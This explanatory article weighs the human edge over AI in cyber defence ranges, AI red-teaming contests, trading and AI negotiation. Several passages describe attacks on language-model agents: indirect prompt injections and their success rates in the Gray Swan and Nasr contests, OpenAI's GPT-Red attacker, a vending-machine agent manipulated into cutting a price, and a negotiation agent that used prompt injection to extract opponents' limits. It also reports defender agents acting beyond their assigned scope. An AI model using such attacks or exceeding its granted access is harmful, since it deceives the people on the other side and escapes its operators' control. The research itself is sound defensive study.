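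Zero Energy did not test whether a security team would have used that time well. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so public versions could behave differently.

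Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did add defenders to their ranges, though these were also AI agents. Without a defender, their attacking agent captured between 41% and 100% of its targets, depending on the network. With a defender, it captured between 0 and 55%. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement reduced the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. On a simulated business network, the defender did not stop the attack but made it three times slower and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. Such a delay can give human experts time to intervene.

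Detecting the attacker quickly did not always lead to a good defence. The researchers also tried alias2-mini, a smaller model from their own company, Alias Robotics. On the business network, it detected the attacker ten times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6. But it failed to replace stolen login details and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An expert checking the response could have corrected either mistake if there was still time.

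CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers with AI will exploit weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them. The results from these ranges support using AI for the first response. None of the defending agents had an expert to help it, so the results do not show that people should stay out of the slower decisions that follow.

### Which human jobs fit the time available?

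Preparation takes up no time during the contest. In one of the simulated military networks, security measures already in place helped alias2-mini protect as many machines as Opus 4.6 did. Claude's tools made a similar difference in 2025. Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave it an outdated tool for the qualifier, and better software helped it manage a complicated network at the regional final. The researchers also assigned agents to separate jobs, such as strengthening the network or responding to attacks.

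This advantage may shrink too. On Zero Energy, the successful models built or repaired their own tools, something AISI had not seen in its ranges before. If an agent can make the tools it needs during an attack, an expert gains less by bringing better ones. Preparation that relies on private knowledge of a company's network could stay useful longer.

Verification is harder to fit into a match, and software already does much of it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), defenders repaired software between repeated attacks. They won a round only if the repaired program still built, resisted the attack and worked normally, so the attacker won if a repair broke the program. Automated tests can check all three conditions much faster than a person can.

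A repair that passes these tests may still leave another way to attack. The same study examined whether a second attack could succeed after a repair had stopped the first. Experts' time is better spent looking for such gaps than rerunning tests, because a gap found in one round can be closed before the next. But an expert can review only a small share of what agents do. The researchers audited 65 of 1,353 records from their own experiments, about 5%. A random sample of that size can reveal a mistake an agent makes often, but will probably miss one that happens only once.

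People also have to choose what to protect. In CyberArena, this choice is built into the scoring, which gives a third of the points for keeping services available. A hospital might rather lose some data than shut down its patient records, while a bank might prefer to suspend payments for an hour. An agent can act on either preference within seconds, but it cannot tell from the network which one is right.

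People also have to decide what an agent may do before the attack starts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared defenders placed at a single point on the network, on every machine, or in central control of all machines. They also saw agents act outside the scope of their assigned tasks. A defender that controls every machine can respond everywhere at once, but it can also lock out the whole company by mistake. Anyone who wants to rule that out must limit its access in advance.

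## Do human red-teamers still find what automated attackers miss?

They did in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that people got past AI models' defences in all 29 test scenarios, while an automated attacker did so in 69%. In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a new automated attacker of the same name succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. Automated attackers had improved a great deal by then, but the two tests also measured human success differently. The first counted a scenario as a human success if any participant broke it, while the second seems to have averaged over people's attacks.

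### What a success rate counts

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken it to a survival rate in a drug trial. Both rates estimate an underlying probability. For red-teaming, this is the chance that a certain kind of attack, with certain goals and resources, makes a system misbehave. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same probability and do so accurately. Red-teamers sometimes compare success after one attempt with success after many, which is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

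A public contest in late 2025 shows how much the unit matters. The security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An attack usually counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. According to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. These were the most and least vulnerable:

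| Model | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |

Opus 4.5 looks almost safe by the first measure and quite vulnerable by the second. It faced about 12,000 attempts, roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have been broken. This calculation is rough because contestants chose where to focus their effort, but it suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others and that more attempts of the same kind would not have broken the harder ones.

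The AI models that often judge whether an attack worked can also introduce errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three chat models as judges and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. Judges can also count failed attacks as successes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for these false alarms turned the apparently best attack into the worst.

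### People who typed and people who wrote scripts

Crucible is a free website where users try to make protected language models reveal secrets or break other rules. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible's 30 language-model challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. About 2% of attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. That rate was 69.5% when they used any automation and 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

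The automation consisted of programs that users ran themselves, so both figures describe people using different methods and cannot show how an AI would do alone. Automated sessions also averaged about 473 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. The researchers sorted sessions partly by length, labelling those with ten or fewer attempts as manual, so someone who tried three prompts and left would count as a failure of the manual approach.

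Users chose their own method, which could bias the result in either direction. People who can write a script are probably more skilled and persistent than the average user, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But they also had more reason to write one for a hard challenge, which would make automation look less useful than it is. On one challenge that 33 people tried, all nine who succeeded had used automation.

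Users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of their challenges, and those who mixed it with manual work solved 63.1%. People may have switched methods because the first one was failing, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that human involvement did harm.

When people did succeed by hand, Mulla and colleagues report that they were 5.2 times faster than with automation, although the median times they give, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 with automation, imply nearly eight times. They attribute this speed to human intuition on creative challenges. But much of the gap may arise because people solved the easier challenges by hand, since few would write a script for something they can solve in 90 seconds. Also, one of the clearest examples, in which people were 6.7 times faster by hand, comes from a challenge that the researchers class as systematic exploration, which they generally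 consider a strength of automation.

### When a crowd broke every defence

Nasr and colleagues came closer to comparing people with an AI working alone. They attacked 12 published defences, and for most of these the original evaluations had found almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one of the automated methods, a language model proposed attacks and revised the more promising ones based on the target's responses, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

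The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
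| The two other participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The best individual beat the search by about two scenarios. The crowd's lead was much larger, but the crowd also had far more attempts. If 300 people each have a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, and their chances are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expected several independent runs to do better, because results varied a lot between runs. Making each run longer would probably have helped less, since most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

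Even so, people broke all nine scenarios that the search failed to break. This matters more in red-teaming than it would in chess, where a human-AI team must choose one move. A developer can use every weakness that people and programs find, so a person who does worse than the program on average can still help by finding weaknesses it missed. A failed human attempt takes time and money but does not undo what the program found.

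### How GPT-Red beat the human baseline

According to *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI's earliest red-teaming relied mainly on people, including the outside experts who tested its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. In its 2026 announcement, OpenAI argues that such exercises take too long to organise and cannot produce enough varied attacks to train a model on.

OpenAI's alternative, GPT-Red, learned by attacking a range of other models while they learned to resist it. The company's paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model started from GPT-5.5 and that its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

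GPT-Red was tested on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, which were not part of its training, with GPT-5.1 as the target. AI models wrote new attacks to replace the contestants'. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average. Of the results, this is perhaps the worst news for human red-teamers, because GPT-5.5 had no special training for the job and no chance to try its attacks first. It did much better once it could test and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still.

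OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts either side could make. GPT-Red had a limited number of trial queries, and it also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number. Contestants had no common limit and averaged about 585 attempts each, spread over many models and scenarios, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of all activity. GPT-5.1 joined only in the contest's second wave and received fewer attempts than any other model. Contestants could also see a response and revise their attack before asking for a verdict. GPT-Red may have had better feedback, because its testing tool could return more information, including verdicts from AI judges and the probabilities the target assigned to its words.

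The 13% also understates what people achieved together. In the original contest, they broke at least 35% of the available scenarios on every model, including GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average success rate, so the 13% is probably the share of human attacks that worked, not the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke. Counting the contestants' combined results would narrow the gap, although GPT-Red might also break more scenarios with several independent runs.

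Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider. The test could not measure this because it used scenarios people had already written. It also did not establish whether people broke any of the scenarios that GPT-Red failed to break.

No one tested GPT-Red with an expert's help either, and measuring the advantage human experts provide would require that test. GPT-Red responds well to examples and general guidance, so an expert could steer it.

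### Why the order can flip

As in Go, a defence that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones. MetaSecAlign, one of the defended models that Nasr and colleagues tested, had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but their adaptive automated search succeeded 96% of the time. A person or program that invents new attacks therefore has an advantage over one that reuses old ones.

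OpenAI's later results show how quickly old attacks stop working. When the company replayed human attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, none succeeded. Fewer than 4% of the new attacks GPT-Red wrote for the contest's scenarios worked. If developers keep training models against GPT-Red, the remaining weaknesses will increasingly be those it tends to miss. People who attack differently could then become more useful again, at least until OpenAI trains a better attacker.

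People can also do better than automated attackers against new kinds of target. GPT-Red's 84% comes from a type of attack it had practised extensively, and it had less training on images, on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and on getting a model to produce forbidden content. An experienced person can start on a new product the day it appears, while an automated attacker may do poorly until someone builds suitable training scenarios. That advantage may not last long. OpenAI also set GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, and GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. But people had chosen the goals and given it a simulation to practise on.

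As in puzzle contests, automated attackers have an advantage when attempts are easy to repeat. One automated session on Crucible failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have kept going that long. Repetition is less useful when the attacker needs a new idea. In the Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. The largest worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families, including the largest, each came from a single contestant. Once a person has found such an attack, a program can try variations on it far faster than that person could.

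Automated attackers can also find new kinds of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack. Contestants had used the same class in the 2025 contest, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues catalogued. People and GPT-Red seem to have found it separately, so in this case a developer could have learned about the weakness from either one.

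Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 comparison on newer models with equal budgets for both sides. The Gray Swan contest has continued, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other leading developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes, which the report describes as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. One reason to keep holding contests is that models increasingly resist known attacks, so fixed tests reveal less about what a determined attacker could do, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Developers' willingness to pay for contests suggests they still expect to learn something from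 people, but it doesn't show how much people add to a program like GPT-Red.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

All these success rates depend on how testers defined misbehaviour before the attacks began. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a tester counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as misbehaviour. A simple program could then score every attack without error, but nobody would learn anything about safety from the result.

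The organisers of a public exercise at DEF CON in 2024 had to decide what counted as a flaw in a real model, because there was no standard definition, according to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document that describes how a model and its safeguards should behave. Because a model's responses vary at random, participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad responses, not just that it had produced one.

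Software helped meet that second requirement by running the same prompt many times. People still had to decide which failures were worth looking for, and a team of human judges worked all weekend to assess every report. CSET concludes that organisations that automate their red-teaming will probably still need experts in the areas they test, because what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective and uncertain.

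In the Gray Swan contest, people exercised much of this judgement in advance. In one scenario, the harmful action was marking an email as read. That is normally harmless, but this email contained an important contract deadline that the user would then miss. Once the designers had decided this was harmful, software could check whether the agent had done it. An AI judge then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack. People chose the pass mark of 7 based on earlier contests, without tuning it on the new data. A different pass mark could have changed every model's success rate.

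Criteria written in advance can still fail when a strong automated attacker looks for gaps in them. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to earn high scores without revealing anything useful about the defence. The researchers then checked all of their successful attacks by hand. Human inspection also caught a grading error when OpenAI replayed the old human attacks against GPT-5.6, where the only success the automatic grader recorded was a mistake.

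The Gray Swan contest drew too many attacks for people to check them all. Contestants submitted 67,634 for judging, and at a minute each, reviewing them would have taken one person more than 1,100 hours. In the 2025 contest that Nasr and colleagues describe, software judged the attacks first, and human judges stepped in when contestants appealed. Appeals catch successes that the software missed, but contestants have no reason to report a success wrongly credited to them. To find those errors, someone has to check a sample of the attacks that the software accepted.

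## Does human judgement still pay in markets full of algorithms?

Between 2001 and 2018, human judgement helped in at least one task, predicting share prices a year ahead. An AI model usually became more accurate when researchers gave it human analysts' forecasts. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with the AI of 2026. Language models that trade by themselves have mostly failed to beat the market, but that doesn't show whether an expert could help them.

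### Why a good signal stops paying

A trading signal, meaning any information that helps predict a price, loses value as others use it, whereas a strong chess move stays strong however many people know it. Suppose a shop chain's shares will rise from $100 to $104 when it reports its sales, and satellite images of its unusually full car parks help funds predict the rise. The first fund to see the images can buy at close to $100. Its buying pushes the price up, so the next fund may pay $102 and the one after that $103.50. Once every fund has the images, the price is near $104 before the report comes out, and the images are worth almost nothing.

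Success in trading is also relative. Investors together own the whole market, so before costs, one can beat the market's return only if others fall short of it. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the market and other well-known sources of risk would have paid. If every fund's AI improves by the same amount, the average alpha does not rise.

Markets also change, unlike the rules of chess. In July 2025, cheap shares that many traders had bet against rose sharply. Algorithmic funds did badly at the same time because their models tend to avoid such shares, according to the investment news site Oninvest.

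### What is left for people who know more

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to collect. If they did, anyone could get the information free from the price, so nobody would pay to collect it, and it would never reach the price. Prices must therefore stay slightly wrong, by enough to repay the traders who do the research.

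In their model, the benefit of being informed falls as more traders become informed. Traders keep paying for information until

benefit of being informed = cost of becoming informed

Suppose a signal is worth $100 million a year, split equally among the funds that use it. If it costs each fund $10 million to find, ten funds can use it and break even. If AI cuts the cost to $1 million, a hundred can. Each then earns a tenth as much, and probably less, because a hundred funds trading on the same signal leave smaller errors in the price.

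Knowledge that AI makes cheap to collect should therefore soon pay very little. Knowledge that remains expensive for everyone else to collect can still pay well, especially for someone who already has it, such as an engineer with 20 years in an industry. But a fund with a private data set could earn the same reward without a human expert.

Tools for finding trading signals are spreading. Registrations for a research contest run by the hedge fund WorldQuant almost doubled in a year as AI helped more students build trading models, according to KSL's *AI use lifts participation in WorldQuant contest*. Hedge funds that used AI to invest outperformed others in the early years, but their lead later shrank, even among the first adopters.

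Fund managers' trades show a similar split between common and rare knowledge. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) used AI to predict from past behaviour whether mutual fund managers would buy or sell, and got the direction right for 71% of trades. The least predictable managers strongly outperformed their peers, while the most predictable underperformed. Within each manager's portfolio, the positions that were harder to predict also did better. Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that genuine alpha comes from the non-routine trades.

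That is what we would expect if routine trades are easy to copy. But the study predicted what managers would do, not what an AI would have done in their place. A trade may be unpredictable because the manager had private information, used good judgement or simply traded a different kind of share, and only some of these would help a fund that already had a strong AI.

### From fractions of a second to years

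People no longer make the trades at the shortest time horizons. A program can react to a price change in far less than a thousandth of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to respond to something on a screen. *Algorithmic Trading vs Human-Led Strategies*, a review of recent evidence, concludes that high-frequency algorithms earn better returns for their risk at these speeds by exploiting tiny pricing errors and tightly controlling how much they hold. People still design the programs, set their limits and supervise them, so their contribution comes almost entirely before trading starts.

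At longer horizons, traders have time to use judgement, and the results depend on market conditions. *Algorithmic Trading vs Human-Led Strategies* reports that systematic funds tended to lose less in recent downturns, while discretionary managers gained more in the recoveries.

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, made a much larger comparison, using records of 9,137 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. They classed a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "computer" or "statistical", and as discretionary otherwise. They left small funds out of the main comparison, then subtracted the returns the funds could have earned from well-known sources, such as holding shares and bonds or buying recent winners. Macro funds bet on broad movements in currencies, bonds and other markets, and equity funds trade shares.

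| Type of fund | Yearly return above cash | Yearly alpha | Alpha divided by its volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.1% | 1.2% | 0.25 |

All the returns are after fees. Systematic macro funds had much higher alpha than discretionary ones, but they also took about twice the risk, and the difference in alpha was not statistically significant. Among equity funds, the alphas were almost identical. Funds of the same type differed far more. The average return of a fund at the 75th percentile was 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points a year higher than that of a fund at the 25th.

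All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds. They did not count trend-following in futures markets as a well-known source of return, because researchers had not documented it properly by 1996. Many systematic macro funds trade this way, so counting it would probably have reduced those funds' alpha.

The comparison is between two styles of management, so it cannot show how much human judgement adds to a model. The two funds would earn similar returns if the discretionary manager copied a good model and added nothing, or if the manager started with a worse model and improved on it a great deal.

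Oninvest describes a study by António Freitas Miguel and Yihao Cheng of 3,915 US equity funds from 2000 to 2019, of which 217 strictly followed a mathematical model. The model-driven funds had no lasting advantage. Those that did badly often continued to do badly, and those that reached the top fell back more sharply than funds run by people. Oninvest suggests that the models train on similar data and that specialists take their ideas with them when they change jobs, so profitable methods spread to other funds.

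In the first half of 2025, many funds run by people noticeably outperformed most algorithmic strategies, which Oninvest attributes mainly to President Trump's unpredictable decisions. Yet two strategies at AQR, a large quantitative firm that had extended its use of algorithms, each returned more than 11% over the same period, and six months is too short to support firm conclusions about either approach.

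Headlines about funds that use AI are even weaker evidence. Duprey (2026) reported in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* that the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost 65% of its value in a quarter. The fund had borrowed as much as four times its own capital, so the loss is weak evidence about whether its people or its AI picked good shares.

### When analysts improved an AI's forecasts

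Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, came closer to measuring a human edge by building an "AI analyst" and then adding human forecasts to it. Stock analysts publish target prices, which are their estimates of what a share will cost in 12 months. For each of about 820,000 target prices from 2001 to 2018, the AI made its own prediction using public information available up to the day before the analyst's forecast.

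The AI used company accounts, past returns, conditions in the industry and the wider economy, and measures of tone in company filings. It learned from the three years before each forecast, or longer if those years included a falling market. The researchers tried several machine-learning methods and combined the three best. Analysts beat the simplest model in 76% of cases but the final combination in only 44%. Analysts who had been in the better half of their profession in each of the previous five years only matched the combination.

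The researchers then trained a second version of the AI that also used the analysts' forecasts from the previous 90 days and information such as the analysts' experience. This version was more accurate than the AI alone 55.8% of the time. It did better in 16 of the 18 years, and its margin tended to grow. The 2024 journal version of the paper puts the figure at 54.8%, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect.

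The benefit was clearer for very large errors, meaning those worse than 90% of analysts' past errors on the same company. The combined version avoided 32% of the AI's errors of this size, and it made one in only 1.3% of the cases where neither the AI nor the analyst had.

This is good evidence that analysts had knowledge the AI lacked. Their forecasts helped most with shares that were hard to trade, companies at risk of financial distress, and companies whose value lay in things like research rather than factories. Information about such companies is harder to find and interpret, so this fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

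But software decided how much weight to give each human forecast, and it could learn to ignore analysts where they were usually wrong. The medical and bail studies showed that reviewers who override an AI often fail to set aside their own judgement in such cases. The combined version also used forecasts from many analysts, so it does not show what one expert would have added.

The growing margin may not come entirely from human judgement. Analysts were using better software over time, so some of what they passed on to the AI may have come from other AI systems. Cao and colleagues found evidence of this. After satellite data on shops and restaurants became available, analysts covering the affected companies improved relative to the AI, but the improvement was significant only at brokerage firms that had been hiring AI specialists.

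Ye studied forecasts of company earnings in 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024 and found a trend in the opposite direction. Analysts were still more accurate than machines at short horizons, but machines had narrowed the gap by improving faster. The study compared people and machines working separately, so it does not measure the human edge.

Both sets of results come mostly from before AI could read a company's filings as an analyst does. Current language models can, and they may now provide some of what analysts used to contribute, though not what analysts learn in private conversations.

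### Language models that trade alone

Recent contests have tested language models without human help. In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, four of six models lost money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The season ended in November 2025, with final balances ranging from $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 MAX to $4,126 for GPT-5.

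In a later round, eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks in four contests, with $10,000 each in every contest. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. They often traded too much. Given the same instructions, one Qwen model made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20, which had the best result, made 158.

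The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. One profitable model is very weak evidence of trading skill, because if each of eight models had an independent 30% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 94% of the time.

A high return can also come from taking more risk or from a rising market. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test by Tsinghua University researchers in which models traded Chinese shares with the companies' identities hidden. From the start of 2024 to April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% and another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%, while the CSI 300 share index rose 36.9%.

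To separate skill from such effects, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six small and mid-size models trade 56 large US companies in 91 simulated runs. Each run covered one of three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, or the rising market of 2026 up to November. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. When Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same industry, the random stocks did about as well as the agents' choices.

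The agents preferred companies with good news, but that news did not predict the following week's returns. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies. During the 2020 crash, the agents cut their shareholdings from 69% of their money at the market's peak to 14% at its low, and had raised them to only 42% by the end of June. In 2026, no model's average return exceeded 8.1%, while a simple rule of buying rising shares returned 19.0%.

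These results suggest there is room for an expert to help, but they don't show that one could. Most professional fund managers also fail to beat the market, and a person watching in March 2020 might have panicked too. Stronger models may do better than the ones Wang tested.

The public evidence probably also over-represents failures. ThinkAdvisor quotes Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, as saying that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that anyone who gets an AI trading strategy to work will keep quiet about it. The same applies to anyone who finds a good way to combine an expert with an AI.

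### How much of a result is luck?

In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points, so one run of each is not enough to rank most of them.

Even after removing the effects of the market, luck typically moved an agent's result by about 7.2 percentage points over a year. Luck grows with the square root of time, so over two weeks it would typically move the result by about 1.4 points. An agent with an excellent real alpha of 5% a year would gain only 0.2 points from it in two weeks, about a seventh of the effect of luck. Luck would have an even larger effect in contests where the models can borrow.

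Longer contests help slowly. For an alpha to reach twice the typical size of luck, which is roughly the usual standard of evidence, the test would have to last this long:

| True alpha per year | Years of trading needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 5% | 8 |
| 3% | 23 |

Even then, bad luck would hide the alpha about half the time. Competitors could also copy the strategy long before the test ended.

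Researchers short of data usually test strategies on past prices, but this works badly for language models because their training data may include what happened. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time. Timing errors can also create false profits. One simple rule for trading on company news seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when it could use headlines published after the market had closed, but lost 0.07% with the correct timing. Human experts also remember what happened in 2020 and 2022, so replaying those years cannot fairly test a human-AI team.

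A live test could run copies of the same AI over the same days, half of them with an expert's help. Comparing each helped copy with an unaided one would cancel much of the market's effect. But if unaided copies varied as much as they did in Wang's tests, the test would need about 40 pairs to detect an expert who added two percentage points over the period. One expert could hardly give 40 copies independent advice, so the test would have to involve many experts.

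### What people add before the trading starts

People can reliably change how much risk an AI takes. Wang told an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or hostile. In all six pairs of runs, the agent put less of its money in shares with the rule than without it, by about 30 percentage points on average, and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 9.4 points smaller. The rule did not make the agent better at picking shares. The person contributed by deciding how large a loss was acceptable.

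As in hacking contests, the software around the model matters too. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several agent designs with different models in live markets for shares and cryptocurrencies, and found that the design affected the agents' behaviour more than the choice of model did. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with high scores on general tests did not necessarily trade well. Someone who knows markets may therefore gain more from designing a better agent than from switching to a model with higher test scores. Wang advises people who build trading agents to supply the signals themselves and let the AI carry out the rules.

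### What if every AI makes the same mistake?

AI traders may leave profits for others if they all limit their trading in the same way. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several trading programs had private information about an asset's value. Trading heavily on such information pushes the price towards the true value and reduces everyone's profit. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned by trial and error to trade less than they would have in open competition, and they earned higher profits as a result.

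Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In the first, the programs learn that if any of them trades too heavily, the large price movement will lead the others to do the same, wiping out the gain. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of the field, explains that this works only when prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large. In the second, the programs share a flaw in how they learn. For example, a program that loses money on a heavy trade through bad luck may stop trying such trades and never learn that they usually make money. This can persist even in efficient markets.

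Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was none. The objection to the label is fair, but prices in the simulation still reflected less information than they would have under competition.

The review also warns that traders whose AI uses the same model or similar data may make the same errors. Markets can cope with mistakes that cancel out, but shared mistakes push prices in one direction. So far, though, the returns of hedge funds that use AI have moved together less than those of other hedge funds.

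If shared errors among AIs became common, someone who didn't make them could profit by trading against them. An expert with independent knowledge would be well placed to do so, provided they could tell a shared error from a correct view that many AIs had reached. A fund could also look for these errors with an AI trained on different data, in which case it would not need the expert.

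## Does skill in directing AI outlast skill in the contest itself?

Skill in directing AI probably outlasts skill in the contest itself, but perhaps not for long. Once an AI plays better than people do, experts can still write its instructions, build its software or plan its strategy. In one 2026 study, human-written instructions raised agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points, while instructions the agents wrote for themselves lowered their success rates. By October, an agent that could test and revise its instructions did slightly better than it did with human-written ones.

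### Four ways to direct an AI

The idea that expertise moves from playing to directing goes back at least to Kasparov's claim that a good process can beat a stronger player. Directing involves several jobs, which may not last equally long:

- writing instructions, which tell the AI in ordinary language how to behave
- building the harness
- choosing a strategy before the start, such as how low to bid in an auction
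- allocating computing power, which means deciding how many attempts to pay for and which to abandon.

Most of this work happens before the contest, so it does not count towards the human edge. Measuring its effect would require an expert to prepare one competitor and the AI to prepare another, both given the same model, time and computing power. In the closest existing contests, people or models prepare competitors that then play without help.

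### What won the negotiation contest?

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained without further help. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people from more than 40 countries took part and that their 451 agents completed 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers scored each agent on the value it won for itself, the total value of the deal, the impression it left on the other side and how quickly it finished.

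Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In the rental and job negotiations, an agent with no warmth or dominance in its instructions would earn about 1,200 points on average. The researchers' estimates imply that maximum warmth would add about 260 points overall but subtract about 60 among negotiations that ended in a deal. However, warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in points, so knowing that warmth helped gave an entrant little control over any one result.

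The overall winner's instructions told the agent to work out its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's priorities before making an offer, and to keep this analysis hidden. Another agent, Inject+Voss, was among the best at claiming value. It used a prompt injection to make opponents reveal what they would accept, then applied a questioning technique from a book by the negotiator Chris Voss. Its opponents' impressions of it ranked in the bottom 12%.

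Both entries combined knowledge of bargaining with knowledge of how language models behave. Entrants ranged from students to professionals and reported their experience with negotiation and with AI, but the main paper does not say whether either kind of experience predicted success. People submitted every entry, so the contest did not test human-written instructions against ones an AI had written by itself.

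Some of the winning ideas may already be less useful. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, and developers now train models to resist prompt injections, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

### Do instructions matter less than the model?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that they do. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should bargain. The agents then traded without human help in four copies of the same market. Two copies used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

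For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

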